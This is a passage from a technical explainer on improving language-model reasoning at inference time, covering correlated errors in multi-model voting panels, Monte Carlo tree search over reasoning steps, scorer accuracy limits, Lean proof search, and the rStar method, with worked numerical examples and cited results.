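Each factor in the product is the chance that the next model is wrong, given that the $j$ models before it were wrong. For three models with accuracy 0.6 and $s = 0.5$, a correlation of 0.5 gives $k = 1$ and factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. All three models err on $0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 22.4\%$ of problems, and they give the same wrong answer on an eighth of those, so the floor is 2.8%. A correlation of 0.1 gives factors of 0.40, 0.46 and 0.51, and a floor of 1.2%.

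The rate of shared misconceptions matters more here than the correlation. With $s = 0.9$ and a correlation of 0.5, the floor is 16.3%. The formula also assumes that $s$ is the same for every problem. If instead all the models that err share a misconception on half the problems, and none do on the other half, the average of $s$ is still 0.5. But the floor is then half of 22.4%, or 11.2%, and adding models lowers it much more slowly.

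A version with several popular wrong answers matched Liu's data well, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points for the floor and 2.8 for the panel's accuracy. The measured floor was zero on both AIME sets, 0.4% on MATH-500 and 3.0% on GPQA. This version needs labels to measure its inputs, so it can't predict how a panel will do on an unfamiliar kind of question.

The GPQA figure is six questions out of 198. In two of them, the models were right but the grading program rejected the form of the answer. In a third, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole, but the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. A better example of a shared mistake is a question about a particle accelerator, where every model set up the count the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

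### How often models make the same mistake

Larger studies find much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on this data. Accuracy mattered more, and the paper's regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both were wrong.

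Accurate models' errors may overlap partly because of the questions themselves. These models fail mainly on questions that are unusually hard or have a wrong label, and such questions may lead every model to choose the same option. Whatever the cause, the models accurate enough to be worth including in a panel are the ones whose remaining errors overlap most.

A small comparison by Ding also found shared errors between models from two companies. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as many as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be luck.

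Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined what choosing models from different families achieves. In their experiments two models judge the same claims as true or false. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation of these errors is $\rho$, both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

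If two models each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces shared errors to 6.8%. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from models' internal activations, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and they rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. Users who accept a less accurate model for variety can easily lose more from its extra errors than they gain from the lower correlation.

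The companies that made two models are a crude guide to how much the models differ, and there may be better ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' responses to open-ended prompts together, after allowing for length and character frequencies. Pairs whose responses compressed poorly together shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Five-model panels chosen for poor joint compression, without using any labels, gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other panels of similar ability.

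### What a panel can't exceed

Coverage limits the accuracy of a panel of models just as it limits that of repeated samples from one model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), so no vote or routing rule choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%.

Pairwise correlations between models' errors don't determine how often all the models fail together, which limits the accuracy of any method that selects among their answers. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and their errors are pairwise uncorrelated. If the number of wrong models is always zero or two, they never all fail, and a perfect selector scores 100%. If it is always one or three, with the four possible patterns equally likely, they all fail a quarter of the time. Chen found that a standard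 statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations underestimated joint failure on MATH-500 by a factor of about 2.5, and the underestimate grew with the number of models.

Joint failure also depends on the question format. On the same 79 GPQA questions, the rate was about zero when the models chose among four options and 12.7% when they wrote their own answers. Guessing probably explains much of that difference, since a large pool of models will nearly always include one that picks the right letter.

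If a grading program wrongly rejects every model's answer to a problem, the problem is counted as a joint failure. Such errors have probably inflated some of these numbers. The best of Chen's 67 models scored 83.6% on the MATH-500 problems, although Vals AI had recorded 96.40% for the best model in January. In Liu's experiment, twelve samples from Qwen alone included a right answer to all but 7 of the full 500 problems. Several of Chen's 17 joint failures may therefore be problems where the grading program rejected right answers. Liu's MMLU-Pro results have a similar problem. The four-model panel scored 45.8%, but one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% alone in Chen's tests. This makes the 14.3% shared-error floor that Liu reports for MMLU-Pro hard to trust.

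### Why a vote can lose to its best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The majority vote was correct on 84.3% of them, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge needed to answer the questions, but that correlated errors keep a vote from finding the right answers.

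The 98.4% figure is not evidence of collective knowledge, since 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905 and averaged 0.746, so the vote did nearly 10 points better than the average model. Correlated errors only partly explain why it lost to the top four models. It also lost because the other eleven could outvote them.

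Unequal strength is enough to produce this result even when errors are independent. Consider two panels of three models, both with an average accuracy of 70%, on questions with only one possible wrong answer:

| Members' accuracy | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 78.4% | 70% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79.2% | 90% |

The two panels' votes are almost equally accurate, but the first panel's vote is 8 points above its best member and the second's is 11 points below. Chen found that votes in real panels also tended to fall below the best member. Across all 455 possible three-model panels drawn from 15 models, the vote averaged 10 points below the best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on a set of easier benchmarks.

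Chen also ran the comparison with models of more similar strength, scoring between 74% and 86.5%. A vote among three different models beat a vote over three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated samples. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been chance. These gains are more believable than Liu's 20 points as estimates of the benefit of models making different errors, and they are close to Liu's results for equally strong models.

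Adding more models helps less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli calls them judges, but on this task each model simply answers the question, as in Liu's jury. A standard formula converts $n$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

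The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. The vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The labels were the majority opinions of 100 people on sometimes ambiguous sentences, so a shared "error" may just be a different reading. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss when models judge other models' answers, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

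How much a panel helps depends on the model it is compared with. It can add a lot to a weak model, as Liu's did on AIME 2024, because the other members can answer questions that the weak model can't. It adds a few points to a strong model if the other members are about as strong, get different questions wrong, and rarely agree on a wrong answer. Panels work better on mathematics problems with numerical answers than on multiple-choice questions or factual questions where the models have learned the same mistake. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from polling models on five benchmarks without a convenient way to check answers, even with 25 times the compute of a single sample.

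Identifying the best member of a panel, in order to use it alone, requires labels from similar questions. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the best member of a very unequal panel, and presents agreement mainly as a confidence signal for someone who has no such labels. All four models agreed on 85% of MATH-500 problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, they agreed on only 13% of questions and were right on 77% of those. In Liu's matched comparison on AIME 2024, however, agreement among samples of one model separated right majority answers from wrong ones more sharply than agreement across models did, even though the mixed panel was right more often.

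## Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps

Voting, panels of models and most kinds of self-checking select among finished solutions. If every solution goes wrong at the first step, these methods have no right answer to choose. Tree search evaluates unfinished solutions and uses the results to decide which ones the model should continue.

### From Go to text

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) comes from computer Go. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces its history from a program by Rémi Coulom to AlphaGo, which beat the world's best human players. A Go player often has hundreds of legal moves, and nobody had a good formula for evaluating a position. MCTS programs instead played many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and counted the wins. They recorded the results in a tree, with positions as nodes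 and moves as branches, and played more games from positions with good results.

Unlike a Go program, the version for language models has no opponent's replies to allow for, so it only looks for a good sequence of steps. A node is the question plus the steps written so far. An action is the next step, and adding it to the text gives a child node. A finished path runs from the question to a final answer. In the cyclist problem, one child of the question might add the step "the second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 45", and another might add "60 − 20 = 40 miles remain after the first stop". A path through the first child could finish with 45 − 20 = 25.

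One pass of the search, from the question to a finished answer, is a rollout. It has four phases, which Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, adapted to text:

1. Selection: starting at the question, the program follows one branch at a time until it reaches a node without children.
2. Expansion: the model proposes several next steps from that node, and the program adds each one as a child.
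3. Simulation: the model continues from a new child until it reaches a final answer.
4. Back-propagation: the program scores the finished path and uses the score to update every node along it.

In the simplest version, each node stores the number of rollouts that have passed through it and their average score. If the average was $V$ after $N-1$ visits and the next rollout scores $r$, the new average is

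$$V_{\text{new}} = \frac{(N-1)V + r}{N}$$

When the budget runs out, the program has to choose an answer. It can follow the highest averages down the tree, take the most visited final node, or hold a vote among the answers it has reached. Hao and colleagues often got the best results by returning the path with the highest reward.

### Choosing a branch

The selection phase has to divide effort between steps that have scored well and steps that the search has barely tried. The usual rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At node $s$, it picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

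$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of rollouts that took action $a$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those that took $a$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, since an average of $n$ random results is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The logarithm grows slowly as the other branches collect visits, so the search eventually returns to a neglected branch.

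Suppose a parent has 10 visits, divided among three children:

| Child | Visits | Average score | Bonus at $c=1$ | Total at $c=1$ | Total at $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| Second | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.68 |
| Third | 1 | 0.40 | 1.52 | 1.92 | 0.70 |

With $c = 1$, the rule picks the third child, which has the lowest average but has been visited only once. With $c = 0.2$, it picks the first. The choice switches at about $c = 0.33$.

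If the search selects the third child and the rollout scores 0, that child's average drops to 0.20 over two visits and its total at $c = 1$ drops to 1.29. The search then selects the second child, whose total is 1.39. If the rollout scores 1 instead, the third child's total is 1.79 and the search selects it again.

### What changes with language

A program can list every legal move in Go because the board has only 361 points, but a 20-token sentence drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible versions. Language-model searches therefore sample only a few next steps. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) allowed at most six children per node on GSM8K. They discarded duplicates and kept a node's children fixed once the model had proposed them.

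This limit can leave any node without a useful next step. If the model proposes the only useful step 10% of the time, six samples will all miss it 53% of the time. When that happens, further rollouts through that node can't find it, however well the search allocates them.

Unlike a game of Go, which is already divided into moves, a chain of thought can be divided into steps anywhere. If each step is a single token, the search can consider all the likely options, but the tree needs a new level for every token. If each step is a whole sentence, the tree is shallow, but the search can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible branches. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) suggests making steps small enough for the model to produce varied options, but big enough for it to judge whether an option is promising. Some methods go further and make each node a complete solution, as *When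 LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Each branch is then a rewrite of the solution above it.

The most important difference is where the score comes from. The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, but without a label, the program cannot check whether a model's finished solution is right. The score has to come from a substitute, such as a trained scorer or the model's own judgment. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement, as rStar does. A finished path scores +1 if its answer is currently the most common one in the tree and −1 otherwise. On a misaligned question, this reward steers the search toward the wrong answer, just as extra samples do in a vote.

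Text is convenient for tree search because a program can return to any earlier point by copying the text up to there, whereas a robot or a trading system can't undo what it has done.

### Early systems

Researchers were already using MCTS with language models in 2022, for instance in CoRe, a system for math word problems. Four designs from 2023 differ mainly in what they treat as a step and where they get their scores. Their results were obtained with the models of that time and may not hold for newer ones.

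Tree of Thoughts searches over reasoning steps without using MCTS. In its best-known experiment, GPT-4 played Game of 24, writing one equation per step. To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the model could compute 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 rated each partial solution three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program kept the best five after each step.

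This raised the success rate on 100 fairly hard games from 4% for a single chain of thought to 74%. Keeping only one partial solution gave 45%, and a vote over 100 samples gave 9%. Coverage over 100 ordinary samples was 49%, so tree search did better than a perfect selector would have done on those samples. About 60% of the ordinary samples were already unsolvable after the first equation. Tree search dropped such openings early and used its computation on positions that could still be solved. It can therefore improve coverage as well as selection, if the scores for unfinished solutions are informative.

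Partial solutions are unusually easy to judge in Game of 24, because with two or three numbers left, only a few combinations remain to be tried. This probably explains why GPT-4's ratings of them helped, although Stechly and colleagues found that the same model did worse on this puzzle when it checked its own finished answers.

Reasoning via Planning (RAP), proposed by Hao and colleagues, uses the full MCTS algorithm. In mathematics, the model poses a subquestion as the action, then answers it to produce the next state. The scores combine several signals, including the probability that the model gave to the action and how often repeated answers to the subquestion agree. They can also include the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct.

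On short Blocksworld puzzles, RAP with LLaMA-33B, an early open model, solved 64% on average, a third more than GPT-4 did with an ordinary chain of thought. But a program gave RAP the list of legal moves, and RAP scored each move partly by how many goal conditions it satisfied. Some of its advantage therefore came from knowledge of the puzzle that the designers had built in.

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS, which extends the tree to actions outside the text, such as running code or clicking on a web page. Each node also stores the result of its action. The model scores a node only after seeing this result, and the program combines that score with a measure of agreement among the samples. If a path fails, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the program adds the note to later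 prompts.

With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% of the HumanEval programming tasks. Running a program provides evidence that the model could not have produced by rereading its own code. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the environment had access to the correct answer. Huang and colleagues' objection to early self-correction also applies to the gain there, because a user would not have feedback based on the correct answer.

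Feng and colleagues trained a value function, as AlphaZero (AlphaGo's successor) does, instead of prompting a model for scores. Their language model attempted training problems with known answers, and a second network learned to predict from each partial solution whether the attempt would end correctly. Because this network can score a node immediately, the search does not have to finish a solution on every rollout. The search handled trees up to 64 levels deep, compared with at most 10 in Tree of Thoughts and 7 in RAP.

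The training labels describe whole solutions, so it is uncertain how much credit each step deserves. In the simplest version of this training, a solution that contains a bad step but still reaches the correct answer counts as evidence that the bad step was good.

### Rewordings that look like new moves

A language model can write the same reasoning step in many ways, whereas identical Go moves are easy to recognize. "The second stop is at mile 45" and "subtracting 15 from 60 puts the second stop at 45 miles" are different strings, so standard MCTS gives them separate nodes and visit counts. After several visits to the first version, the second still gets the large exploration bonus for an untried idea.

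In the worked example, suppose the third child rewords the first. If the two share a count of 7 but keep their own averages, the bonus at $c = 1$ is 0.57 for both. The first child's total becomes 1.27 and the third's 0.97, so the rule now picks the second child, at 1.38. The rollout goes to a different approach instead of a rewording of the most-tried one.

Zhang and colleagues calculated what separate counts cost in the long run. They measure this by regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Consider a single choice with one best action and a group of actions that are worse by $\Delta$. With a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$, the rule keeps returning to a worse action until its bonus no longer makes up for $\Delta$. That takes about $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ visits over $T$ rounds. Each visit loses $\Delta$, for a total of $2\ln T/\Delta$. If the group contains $m$ rewordings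 with separate counts, the search pays this cost for each one. Over all groups $g$ of worse actions, the leading terms are

$$R_{\text{separate}} \approx 2\ln T\sum_g \frac{m_g}{\Delta_g}, \qquad R_{\text{shared}} \approx 2\ln T\sum_g \frac{1}{\Delta_g}$$

If every worse action has $m$ versions, counting each version separately multiplies the leading term of the search effort by $m$. Zhang and colleagues prove the same ratio for a fixed tree with fixed rewards.

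The theorem describes very long searches. For $\Delta = 0.2$ and 128 rollouts, the formula gives 243 visits to each inferior action, which is more than the whole search contains. The theorem also assumes that the best action has no rewordings, although in practice a good step has as many as a bad one. The problem is real, but the factor $m$ does not predict how much an ordinary search would save.

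In practice, a program has no list of which steps are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues estimate familiarity from the model's internal representation of the text, using a small network trained on coin flips. Each time a representation appears, the network gets a new list of random targets, each +1 or −1, and it learns to predict the average target at each position in the list. After one appearance, each average is +1 or −1. After $n$ appearances, positive and negative targets partly cancel, and the average squared prediction is about $1/n$, so its reciprocal estimates the count. Similar representations get similar predictions, so visits to one step can raise the estimated count for a reworded version of it.

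They tested the learned counts on five recent sets of competition problems. Each search produced 16 finished paths, and the score was the share that were correct. With the trained model held fixed, replacing ordinary counts with learned ones raised the average score from 29.00% to 32.79% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.79% to 66.50% for Qwen3-4B, gains of 3.79 and 2.71 points. On seven sets of questions that required looking up documents, the gains were only 0.58 and 0.45 points, because the trees for those questions had fewer distinct branches, which limited how much better counts could help.

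The experiments support rewarding unfamiliar steps, but they do not directly test the sharing of visits within one search, so it is less clear that sharing caused the gains. The network was frozen during these tests, so its counts did not change as the search visited new branches. The counts reflected how familiar a kind of step had become in training, and unfamiliar steps received a larger bonus. In a separate test, 16 updates on one response raised the count of a sibling with the same strategy by only 5.5% and lowered the count of one with a different strategy by 3.2%, a far weaker effect than the full sharing in the theorem.

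The main comparison also doesn't include an ordinary vote over independent samples. Since the reward favors the most common answer, the search may be concentrating its paths on an answer that such a vote would have returned anyway.

### How accurate the scores must be

Wei and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that MCTS often gains 10 to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming. A single greedy answer is a weak baseline, and a fairer one is best-of-N, which draws N complete samples, scores each, and returns the best. Best-of-N can use the same scorer as tree search but applies it only to finished solutions.

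Tree search uses the scorer repeatedly, so scoring errors can accumulate. Suppose a search has to choose between a good and a bad branch five times in a row and can't go back. A scorer that is right 90% of the time, independently at each step, gets all five right 59% of the time. At 80% accuracy, this falls to 33%.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how scorer accuracy affects tree search by simulating scorers of different quality. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote database queries and short Python programs. The researchers scored each candidate against the known correct result, then randomly reversed scores at a chosen rate. Tree search did worse than best-of-N when the scorer was right at most 80% of the time. At 90%, tree search's accuracy rose sharply and it began to outperform best-of-N.

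Tree search had no such advantage with real scorers. On Spider, a set of database questions, the best scorer was a model trained for the task and given the result of running each query. In a separate test, it scored a correct query above a wrong one 88.5% of the time. With this scorer, best-of-N answered 70.3% of the questions correctly and tree search 67.5%. With a perfect scorer, best-of-N reached 71.0% and tree search 76.2%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

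The 90% threshold is specific to this setup. Chen and colleagues' search always continued the highest-scoring partial program, without UCT's bonus for less-visited branches. They observed that once a wrong partial program got a high score, the search kept extending it and rarely explored anything else. A search with an exploration bonus might work with a less accurate scorer but need more rollouts.

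*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several search methods that use a trained model to score steps. These included MCTS; beam search, which kept the four best partial solutions after each step; and best-first search, which always continued the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its matching process reward model on 23 mathematics benchmarks.

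| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 8 samples | 71.4 | 82 |
| Best of 8, by score at the last step | 72.7 | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |

Neither MCTS nor beam search differed significantly from best-of-8, but MCTS generated about 11 times as many tokens. Coverage over the eight samples was 79.8%, so the scorer also failed to select many correct solutions.

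The scorer was less reliable at earlier steps, where tree search relies on it most. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was correct near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also weaker on benchmarks unlike its training problems. Choosing the best of 20 candidates at each step did no better than choosing the best of six, perhaps because the larger set mostly added chances to pick an overrated step. This version of MCTS held up relatively well because it used only the scores of finished solutions.

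The averages slightly understate MCTS's performance. It scored 31.7% on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice benchmark, where best-of-8 scored 74.0%, which suggests a fault in how the search handled that format. Without that benchmark, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. MCTS solved seven of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, while the eight samples included a correct answer for only six. This could mean that search reaches solutions that ordinary sampling misses, but a difference of one problem is weak evidence, and MCTS used enough tokens to generate almost 90 samples.

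The study covers only one small model and one scorer, but its result agrees with what Chen and colleagues found with a different task and search. In both cases, the limiting factor was the information in the scores.

The model's internal activity may provide better scores. *GLIDE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a step by whether the changes made at successive layers of the network point in the same direction as the overall change, and by how confident the model was in its tokens. This requires no labels or separate judge. With three small open models proposing steps, it solved 54% of Game of 24 problems, against 43% for an earlier system with the same models and search limits. The signal still comes from the model that wrote the step, so a mistake it makes confidently and consistently could score well.

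### Searching for formal proofs

Formal proof search ends with an exact check of correctness, which searches over ordinary text lack. Two well-known systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and Harmonic's Aristotle, write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Aristotle solved five of the six from 2025.

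In such a search, a node is a proof state, which lists the remaining goals and the available facts. An action is a short command called a tactic. In a proof that the square of an even number is even, the first tactic might replace the number $n$ with $2k$. Lean then returns the new goal of showing that $(2k)^2$ is even. If a tactic does not apply, Lean returns an error, and the search can drop that branch at once.

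This removes several of the difficulties with ordinary text. Tactics divide the proof into natural steps, and the checker determines whether a finished path has succeeded. Two differently written tactics that lead to the same proof state can also share a node, so some differences in wording no longer matter. Aristotle therefore searches a graph, in which different routes can meet, instead of a tree.

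The set of possible tactics is still unbounded, so a model has to propose them, and the search fails if the model never proposes a necessary one. Lean also provides no measure of which of two unfinished proofs is closer to completion. A tactic may split one goal into several that all need proofs, and the branch is then only as promising as its hardest goal. AlphaProof and Aristotle both use learned estimates to guide the search.

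If these estimates overrate a step in a search over ordinary text, the program can return a wrong answer with a high score. In Lean, an overrated step can waste the entire budget, but the checker will still reject an invalid proof. The remaining risk is that someone has translated the original problem into Lean incorrectly, which would make even a valid proof of little use.

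## rStar: tree search checked by a second model

rStar combines tree search and voting with a check by a different model. One small language model writes many solutions to a problem using Monte Carlo tree search. A second small model then receives the first part of each solution and finishes it, and a program keeps the solution if the two answers match. The method needs no labels and no extra training. A team at Microsoft Research Asia and Harvard, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, reported that it raised the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023, from 12.51% to 63.91% on GSM8K. Most of that increase came from the second model, which was far better at these problems than LLaMA2-7B.

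### Replacing self-evaluation with random numbers

Qi and colleagues first tested whether small models can usefully score their own steps, as RAP requires. RAP multiplies two scores for each new subquestion. The usefulness score comes from asking the model whether the subquestion is useful. The agreement score measures how often the model's repeated answers to the subquestion match. The researchers replaced one score at a time with random numbers between 0 and 1 and reran RAP on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

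| Version of RAP | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MultiArith | Mistral-7B, MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.34 | 56.25 | 57.22 | 91.11 |
| Random usefulness score | 22.90 | 55.50 | 52.78 | 90.56 |
| Random agreement score | 22.67 | 49.66 | 47.22 | 81.11 |

They conclude that both models were evaluating their own steps almost at random. The results for Mistral-7B support this well, since random usefulness scores lowered its accuracy by less than a point, while random agreement scores lowered it by 7 to 10 points. The GSM8K result for LLaMA2-7B is harder to interpret because neither replacement made much difference, so the search may hardly have depended on its scores. On MultiArith, LLaMA2-7B's accuracy fell by 4.4 points without its usefulness scores, so these may have contained some information.

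rStar accordingly drops self-evaluation and keeps agreement.

### Five kinds of step

RAP can only extend a solution by posing another subquestion. rStar has five actions, each with its own prompt:

1. Write the next step of the solution.
2. Write all the remaining steps, up to the final answer.
3. Pose the next subquestion and answer it.
4. Answer that subquestion again, this time after worked examples that show their reasoning.
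5. Rephrase the question as a list of conditions.

Action 4 can only follow action 3, and action 5 can only come directly after the original question. The search tries up to five versions of a next step or a subquestion, but only one version of any other action. It runs 32 rollouts per problem, with paths at most five actions long (eight on MATH-500).

Qi and colleagues added the rephrasing action because many wrong answers came from misreading the question, such as missing a condition. In the cyclist problem, the rephrased question would list the 60-mile trip, the stop after 20 miles and the stop 15 miles before the end as separate conditions. This should make the model less likely to leave out the last one and answer 40.

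In a test of rStar's actions on 200 GSM8K questions, LLaMA3-8B scored 70.5% with subquestions alone and 75.0% with all five actions. The rStar paper calls every action crucial, but each addition gained only one to four questions, which could easily be chance.

The variety of actions also doesn't explain most of rStar's advantage over RAP. On the full GSM8K test with the same model, a vote over RAP's search paths scored 56.56%, and a vote over rStar's scored 74.38%. If the 200 questions are typical, rStar's search would score about 70% even when restricted to RAP's single action. Some of the remaining difference comes from the reward, since the vote's accuracy fell to 70.28% when the researchers put self-evaluation back into rStar's search. The rest may come from differences in prompts and implementation.

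### Scoring a path without a label

rStar gives no score to a step when the model writes it. It computes a reward only when a path reaches a final answer, then uses ordinary back-propagation and UCT.

This reward is the confidence of a majority vote, which the program calculates without the label, although the paper describes the reward as depending on whether the path reaches the correct answer. If six of eight sampled endings gave the same answer, for example, that answer would get a reward of 0.75, whether or not it was right. Wei and colleagues also class rStar's reward as majority voting in their survey.

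When the most common answer to a question is wrong, this reward favors it, as a majority vote does, so only the second model can correct the error.

### Finishing a partly hidden solution

For each path, the program picks a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through the steps and hides everything after it. The second model, called the discriminator, receives the question and the visible steps and writes the rest. If its answer matches the path's original answer, the path remains a candidate.

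Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that gives three equations, $a+b=8$, $b+c=-3$ and $a+c=-5$, and asks for the product $abc$. The first model adds the equations to get $2a+2b+2c=0$, so $a+b+c=0$. Substituting each equation into this gives $a=3$, $b=5$ and $c=-8$, so the product is $-120$. The program hides everything after $a+b+c=0$.

The paper shows two possible completions. In one, the discriminator also gets 5, 3 and −8, so its answer is −120 and the path passes. In the other, it finds $b=5$ but then calculates $-3-5$ as $-2$. This gives $c=-2$ and a product of $-30$, so the path fails.

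The answer −120 is correct, but the program rejects it because the discriminator makes an arithmetic mistake in the second completion. The completion that passes also contains an error. It gets $b=5$ from the equation $a+(-3-b)=8-3$, but with the true values the left side is −5 and the right side is 5. The program doesn't detect this error because, like a vote, it compares only final answers.

The visible steps make the problem easier, so a weak discriminator is more likely to finish it correctly. But they can also contain the first model's mistake. If the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere from 20% to 80% of the way through a solution, an error at the 30% point will be visible 83% of the time, and an error in the first fifth will always be visible. The discriminator might still notice such an error, but its task is to continue the solution, not to criticize it. The models in Liu's jury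 avoided this problem by solving each question from the beginning.

For each path that passes, the program multiplies the reward by the confidence of the final answer, then chooses the path with the highest product. Both numbers come from the first model, and the discriminator affects the choice only by removing paths.

This makes the result sensitive to a single mistaken approval. Suppose that in the cyclist problem each path to the wrong answer 40 has a reward and a confidence of 0.6, for a score of 0.36, while each path to 25 scores $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. If one path to 40 passes, it beats every path to 25. With five paths to 40 and a discriminator that independently rejects each one 90% of the time, at least one passes 41% of the time. Counting the paths that pass for each answer would be less sensitive to a single mistake.

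The discriminator plays no part in the search, so a wrong verdict affects only one finished path. This makes its task less demanding than that of the scorers Chen and colleagues tested.

### Results against voting and RAP

Qi and colleagues tested five models, all from 2023 and 2024. The discriminator was always Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, so it checked its own solutions when it was also the generator. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K. The single-chain results come from a prompt with worked examples.

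| Generator | Single chain | Vote over 128 samples | RAP | rStar's search with a vote | Full rStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.51 | 23.05 | 24.34 | 27.22 | 63.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.46 | 57.25 | 56.25 | 64.59 | 81.88 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 47.23 | 67.55 | 57.99 | 74.38 | 85.52 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 74.53 | 84.69 | 80.59 | 88.70 | 91.13 |
| Phi3-mini | 83.45 | 88.68 | 81.88 | 90.44 | 90.67 |

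Full rStar had the highest score for every model. On MATH-500, it scored 42.94% with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, against 33.80% for a vote over 128 samples and 18.80% for RAP. With Phi3-mini, it scored 48.60%, against 45.60% for the vote. No whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives 42.94%, so the test set probably did not have exactly 500 problems.

Voting did worst on StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no. Increasing the samples from 8 to 128 lowered accuracy for all five models, for example from 64.34% to 59.53% for Phi3-mini and from 65.50% to 62.01% for Mistral-7B. This suggests that many of the questions are misaligned for these models.

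rStar's search did better than voting there even without the discriminator. A vote over its paths beat the eight-sample vote by 1.2 to 3.9 points. More computation alone is an unlikely explanation, since drawing more ordinary samples made the vote worse. A plausible reason is that the five actions put the same question to the model in different ways, and a mistake that one prompt causes may not occur with another.

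### What the discriminator contributed

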